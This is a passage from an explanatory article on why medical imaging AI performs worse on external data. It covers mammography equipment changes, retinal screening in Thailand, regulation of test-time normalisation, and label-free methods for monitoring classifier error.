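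If external images were no harder, about half the algorithms would do worse on them by chance, so the 81% that did is clear evidence of a real loss. Part of the loss may come from inflated internal scores, since developers usually choose their final model by its internal results. The reviewers found no association between the size of the loss and any study characteristic they examined, so hospitals can't use those characteristics to guess how an algorithm will do on their own images.

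Yu and colleagues could not pool the results because the studies covered different diseases, body parts and performance measures. The external datasets were usually smaller, which makes individual results noisier. Developers may also leave poor external results unpublished, so the typical loss may be larger than the review found.

An overlapping review, *Radiology artificial intelligence* (2022), reports similar findings. Only 31% of the studies it covers used external validation. In the 77 studies that allowed a direct comparison of internal and external results, performance fell by 6% on average on external data, with changes ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. Sixty of the 77 reported a drop of 10% or less.

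In a newer and much smaller review, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025) found only six studies of CT or MRI that met their criteria. The median drop in AUROC was about 0.03. They conclude that specificity tends to fall more than sensitivity, but their figures hardly support this. Four of the six studies report both measures (in percent).

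| Task | Sensitivity, internal | Sensitivity, external | Specificity, internal | Specificity, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, chest CT | 87.9 | 83.4 | 87.2 | 91.2 |
| Prostate cancer, MRI | 96 | 95 | 68 | 67 |
| Tumours, MRI of the nasopharynx | 79.5 | 74.3 | 91 | 92.8 |
| Neck fractures, CT | 85 | 86 | 94 | 70 |

Specificity rose in two studies and fell by one point in a third. The claim therefore depends on the fracture study, whose external images came from older trauma patients. By the review's account, it had 50 patients without fractures. A specificity of 70% in 50 patients is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 56% to 81%, so the loss is probably real but its size is uncertain. (The review has other inconsistencies, such as giving 120 cases as the size of its smallest external dataset, which doesn't fit a study of 100 patients.)

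### New mammography machines and software

Breast screening provides clearer cases, because programmes examine large numbers of women in a standard way and record when the equipment changes.

de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, ran a commercial type of system retrospectively on three years of mammograms, from April 2016 to March 2019, from one regional screening programme in the United Kingdom. During that period the programme upgraded the software on its mammography equipment, and the share of women whom the AI would have recalled for further tests roughly tripled.

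Suppose the AI normally recalls 5% of women. Tripling that rate would add 1,000 recalls per 10,000 women. Screening finds fewer than 100 cancers in a group that size, so almost all the extra recalls would be false alarms.

The remedy was a separate threshold for each software version. With these thresholds, the AI would have recalled 277 of the 303 cancers that screening had found (91.4%) and 47 of the 138 interval cancers (34.1%), which are diagnosed between screening rounds. A new threshold can't change the order of the scores, so this suggests that the upgrade mostly raised the scores rather than reordering them.

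Recomputing the normalisation statistics could in principle correct this kind of failure, because the upgrade affected every image and there is no obvious reason why the mix of women would have changed on the same day. The correction would probably be inexact, because image-processing software often sharpens edges or adjusts contrast locally instead of rescaling the whole picture.

Replacing the training statistics outright would also bring back the problem of rare disease, because developers often train on data with many more cancers than a screening programme sees. A programme could avoid this if it had stored its own statistics from before the upgrade. The share of cancers is about the same in the two periods, so the difference between the old and new statistics comes mainly from the software, and the programme could undo only that difference. It would still have to check the result on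 confirmed diagnoses. A new threshold needs the same check but is much easier to inspect, because it is one number instead of thousands.

Differences between machines have a similar effect. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026) reports a retrospective test of one algorithm on images from three devices. Setting a separate threshold for each device improved screening performance and led the AI to flag nearly a third fewer mammograms. The algorithm still wasn't good enough to work alone, because it sent at least twice as many cases to the radiologists' consensus conference as the existing programme did and performed worse overall than two human readers with a conference. New normalisation statistics would also have to be computed separately for each device.

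The largest of these studies, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), first evaluated Google's mammography system on 115,973 past mammograms from five screening services of Britain's National Health Service, then tested it live. On the past mammograms, the system's sensitivity was 54.1%, against 43.7% for the first human reader, and its specificity was 94.3%, against 95.2%. Both sensitivities are low, probably because the 39-month follow-up also counts cancers that appeared long after the examination.

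They then installed the system at 12 sites, where it processed 9,266 current cases without influencing anyone's care. The installation worked technically, but the system's threshold needed recalibration because the images or patients differed from the earlier data, even though the system had performed well on more than 100,000 mammograms from the same health service. Whether new normalisation statistics would have helped depends on whether the equipment or the women differed.

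### Different patients

The effects of equipment and patients are not always easy to separate. Su and colleagues group shifts in medical imaging by type of imaging, scanning protocol, patients and changes over time, but real changes often fall into more than one group. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) examines seven conditions under which mammograms are taken, including the machine's version, the X-ray exposure, the compression force and the thickness of the breast. Thickness depends on the patient, but it also affects how much exposure the machine needs. A change in a channel's average brightness could therefore come from a new machine setting or from a clinic seeing different patients.

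Sometimes the patients are clearly the main difference between published studies and clinical practice. AuntMinnie's *AI's performance in clinical settings may differ from literature* (2025) reports a conference talk by Sarah Eskreis-Winkler, a radiologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center. Her team assessed breast-imaging AI tools approved by the US Food and Drug Administration and found that they may do worse in practice than in published research, particularly at centres that see many women who have had breast-conserving cancer treatment.

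Surgery and radiotherapy leave scars and distorted tissue that can resemble a tumour. These changes affect only part of the breast, and only in some of the women, so a uniform correction can't remove them. The scarred breasts in a batch could also shift the statistics that the network uses for women without such treatment. Training on more images of treated breasts would be a better remedy. The older trauma patients in the fracture study are probably a similar case, since worn and thinned bone looks different from young bone on any scanner.

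### Retinal photographs in Thai clinics

The best-known field study found failures that no accuracy test on a dataset would have revealed. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand that used a Google system to detect diabetic retinopathy.

Thailand had a good reason to try Google's system for assessing eye photographs. According to MIT Technology Review's report on the study, *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), the country had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes, and nurses could wait up to ten weeks for a specialist to assess a photograph. The system was more than 90% accurate in the laboratory and could in principle return a result within ten minutes.

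Its developers had designed it to reject photographs below a certain quality to protect that accuracy, and it rejected more than a fifth of the photographs taken in the clinics. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* describes differences in lighting between clinics, and blurred or dark areas that made photographs "ungradable". *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, an article in the trade magazine Retinal Physician, reports that between 8% and 39% of images were rejected in Thailand, so a single average may hide large differences.

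Patients whose photographs the system rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Nurses found this frustrating when they saw no sign of disease in the picture, and some spent time retaking or editing it. The health ministry aimed to screen 60% of people with diabetes nationwide every year, or 2.7 million people. If the system rejected the photographs of a fifth of them, roughly 540,000 people would need to see a specialist, or 2,700 for each of the 200 specialists.

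Slow internet connections caused further delays, because the system processed photographs on remote computers. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that each upload took 60 to 90 seconds. If each patient had one photograph taken per eye, a connection that slow could serve only 20 to 30 patients an hour.

Recomputing the normalisation statistics might have helped with photographs that were evenly dim because the room was too dark for every patient, but not with blur, shadows over part of the retina, or batches in which each photograph had a different fault.

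Adapting the quality check itself could be dangerous. If most photographs from a clinic are dark and the network normalises them by their own average, a typical dark photograph no longer looks unusual. The check might then accept pictures in which the signs of disease are invisible. Better lighting, or a nurse's judgement in borderline cases, addresses the cause more directly. The Google team was considering relying on nurses' judgement in such cases when the article appeared.

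Retinal screening with AI has also produced good results. Retinal Physician describes a retrospective evaluation in Scotland in which a deep-learning system kept a sensitivity of 96.6% for observable disease while reducing manual grading to about 44% of episodes. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports a later prospective test at nine primary-care sites in Thailand, where patients received referral recommendations on the spot. The study admitted only people whose retina could be photographed in at least one eye, which is sensible for measuring diagnostic accuracy but means the result doesn't cover everyone who comes to a clinic.

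### Practical obstacles to test-time normalisation

Even where new normalisation statistics suit the cause of a failure, a clinic has reason to hesitate before using them. A patient's result would depend on who else came in that day, which a doctor would find hard to explain to the patient. In the earlier single-channel example, an image with the value −0.5 is not flagged in a balanced batch, whose mean is 0, but is flagged in a batch with 10% tumours, whose mean is −0.8.

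Test-time normalisation also makes scores hard to reproduce, because they depend on the batch in which an image was processed. If someone questions a diagnosis two years later, running the image through the network again will give the original score only if the hospital has kept the statistics from the original batch. ResNet-50 has about 53,000 of these numbers, which fit into a fraction of a megabyte, but the software must link each set to the right patients. Nobody can validate the classifier in advance either, because it is slightly different for every batch.

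Regulation is another obstacle because, in the United States, a manufacturer generally needs a new FDA review for a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan. Once the FDA has accepted the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new submission for each.

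The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. Once the rules apply, a substantial modification will require a new conformity assessment under Article 43. Changes to a system that continues to learn in use will not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment.

Neither provision mentions normalisation statistics. A manufacturer could argue that recomputing them is part of how the approved algorithm operates, because the procedure stays the same. A regulator could reply that the statistics and the results both change. Statistics computed once after an equipment change, checked on labelled images and then frozen should be easier to defend, because they resemble an ordinary software update. Manufacturers make such updates regularly, as *Performance across different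 versions of an artificial intelligence model* (2026) notes for mammography. Frozen statistics also avoid the other two problems.

### Signs of failure without labels

To notice that something has changed, a clinic can most easily watch the share of patients the system flags. At a busy screening centre, a threefold rise like the one de Vries and colleagues found would be obvious within days. They recommend that quality-assurance systems monitor an AI's performance for consistency. But the clinic can't tell the cause from the share alone, and the share can stay the same while the system flags the wrong people.

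Test-time normalisation could make this warning sign less useful. In Vianna and colleagues' ultrasound experiment, the network using test-time statistics classified about the same share of livers as fatty whether all the patients were healthy or all were ill, so a clinic monitoring that share would have seen nothing unusual. As a precaution, a clinic could also run a copy with frozen statistics and monitor its output.

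Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, developed a more formal method for networks that change in use. It estimates a lower limit on the error rate from unlabelled images and raises an alarm when this limit is too high. The method uses the network's uncertainty about each image, which is one minus the probability of the most likely class:

1. Before deployment, collect labelled source images (1,000 in the experiments) and choose the uncertainty threshold that best separates wrong predictions from right ones. Record the share of images that are above the threshold but correctly classified.
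2. After each adaptation, run the changed network on the same source images and choose a new threshold. This is necessary because methods such as Tent make the network more confident about everything.
3. For each new batch, record the share of images above the current threshold, and average it over all batches so far.
4. Subtract the share from the first step, and then a safety margin for the limited number of images. The result is the lower limit on the average error rate.
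5. Raise an alarm if the limit exceeds the source error rate (with its own safety margin) by more than a chosen tolerance, which was five percentage points in most of the experiments.

The safety margins come from a confidence sequence, a statistical limit designed to hold at all times simultaneously, so a clinic can check it after every batch without increasing the risk of a false alarm. In the experiments, the chance of ever raising a false alarm was at most 20% if the assumptions held.

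The main assumption concerns two kinds of image: those that the network flags as uncertain but classifies correctly (FP), and those that it doesn't flag but gets wrong (FN). Measured as shares of all images, they must satisfy

average FP in use ≤ FP on source data + average FN in use.

The following invented figures, given as percentages of all images, show why this matters. They ignore the safety margins. The source error is 10%, so the alarm sounds when the lower limit is above 15%.

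| Situation | Flagged, correct | Flagged, wrong | Not flagged, wrong | True error | Lower limit | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source data | 5 | 7 | 3 | 10 | 7 | no |
| Harder images | 6 | 24 | 6 | 30 | 25 | yes |
| Network hesitant but mostly right | 22 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 25 | yes |
| Network confidently wrong | 2 | 3 | 37 | 40 | 0 | no |

When the images are harder, the assumption holds and the alarm is justified, but a new scanner that only lowers the network's confidence violates the assumption and causes a false alarm. In the last row, the assumption holds and the limit of zero is correct but useless. The guarantee limits false alarms but does not ensure that the monitor detects every failure.

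In Schirmer and colleagues' experiments, the monitor detected most failures. When they gradually added noise to ImageNet pictures, its lower limit stayed close to the one obtained with true labels. Under the most severe noise, it raised an alarm within 25 steps for all the adaptation methods they show. It also detected a loss of accuracy on school portraits from later years, and correctly raised no alarm on clean ImageNet pictures or on satellite images where errors rose but stayed within the tolerance. Treating average uncertainty as the error rate missed the problem in all but one case in their first experiment.

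They also made Tent collapse on purpose, with a very large learning rate, until it assigned every picture to the same class. The monitor detected this soon afterwards. Although the monitor relies on the network's own confidence, its second step can reveal the damage because a collapsed network also misclassifies the labelled source images. The monitor might miss failures of test-time normalisation, which doesn't alter the weights. Source images normalised with their own statistics would still get the right labels, even when a batch from a single class did not.

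The monitor's performance also depends on the uncertainty measure. When it used the network's own uncertainty, it failed to raise an alarm under severe shifts for methods that adapt only the last layer. Using the distance from an image's features to the nearest class instead gave a much better limit. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that checking whether a measure suits a new method requires labelled target images.

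A hospital would face further difficulties. The main experiments contain no medical images, and the theory assumes that images arrive independently, which isn't true of several scans of one patient. The monitor also averages errors from the day it starts. If a network has an error rate of 10% for 1,000 batches and a scanner upgrade then raises it to 40%, the average passes 15% only after another 200 batches, and any safety margin would add to the delay. Restarting the monitor after every known equipment change would avoid this delay, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

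Overall error is also the wrong measure for a rare disease. If eight women in 1,000 have cancer, missing all of them adds at most 0.8 percentage points to a network's error rate, far below a tolerance of five points. A screening programme would need a measure that gives missed cancers much more weight.

### Agreement between models

A second classifier can provide another warning without labelled images. If two classifiers predict different classes for an image, at least one is wrong, so their error rates add up to at least the share of images on which they disagree. If they disagree on 30% of images, their average error rate is at least 15%.

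The true error can be far higher than the minimum implied by two networks' disagreement, because both can make the same mistake. D'Amour and colleagues' identically trained ResNet-50s disagreed on 51% of ObjectNet pictures, which implies an average error of at least 25.5%. Their actual error was about 74%. Networks that share training data, or that both use statistics from the same one-sided batch, are especially likely to be wrong together.

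If agreement rose and fell with accuracy in a regular way, a developer could measure the relation on labelled data, then estimate accuracy at a new hospital from agreement alone. This works only if the same relation holds at the new hospital. On Camelyon17-WILDS, a model's accuracy at the training hospitals poorly predicted its accuracy at the test hospital, so a relation fitted at the training hospitals could be badly wrong too.

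A clinic can use these methods to decide when to collect labels, but not as a substitute for labels. Further tests usually settle false alarms within weeks, but missed cancers take longer to count. At eight cancers per 1,000 women, a programme has to screen about 6,250 women to see 50 cancers, and some of those the AI misses are found only years later.
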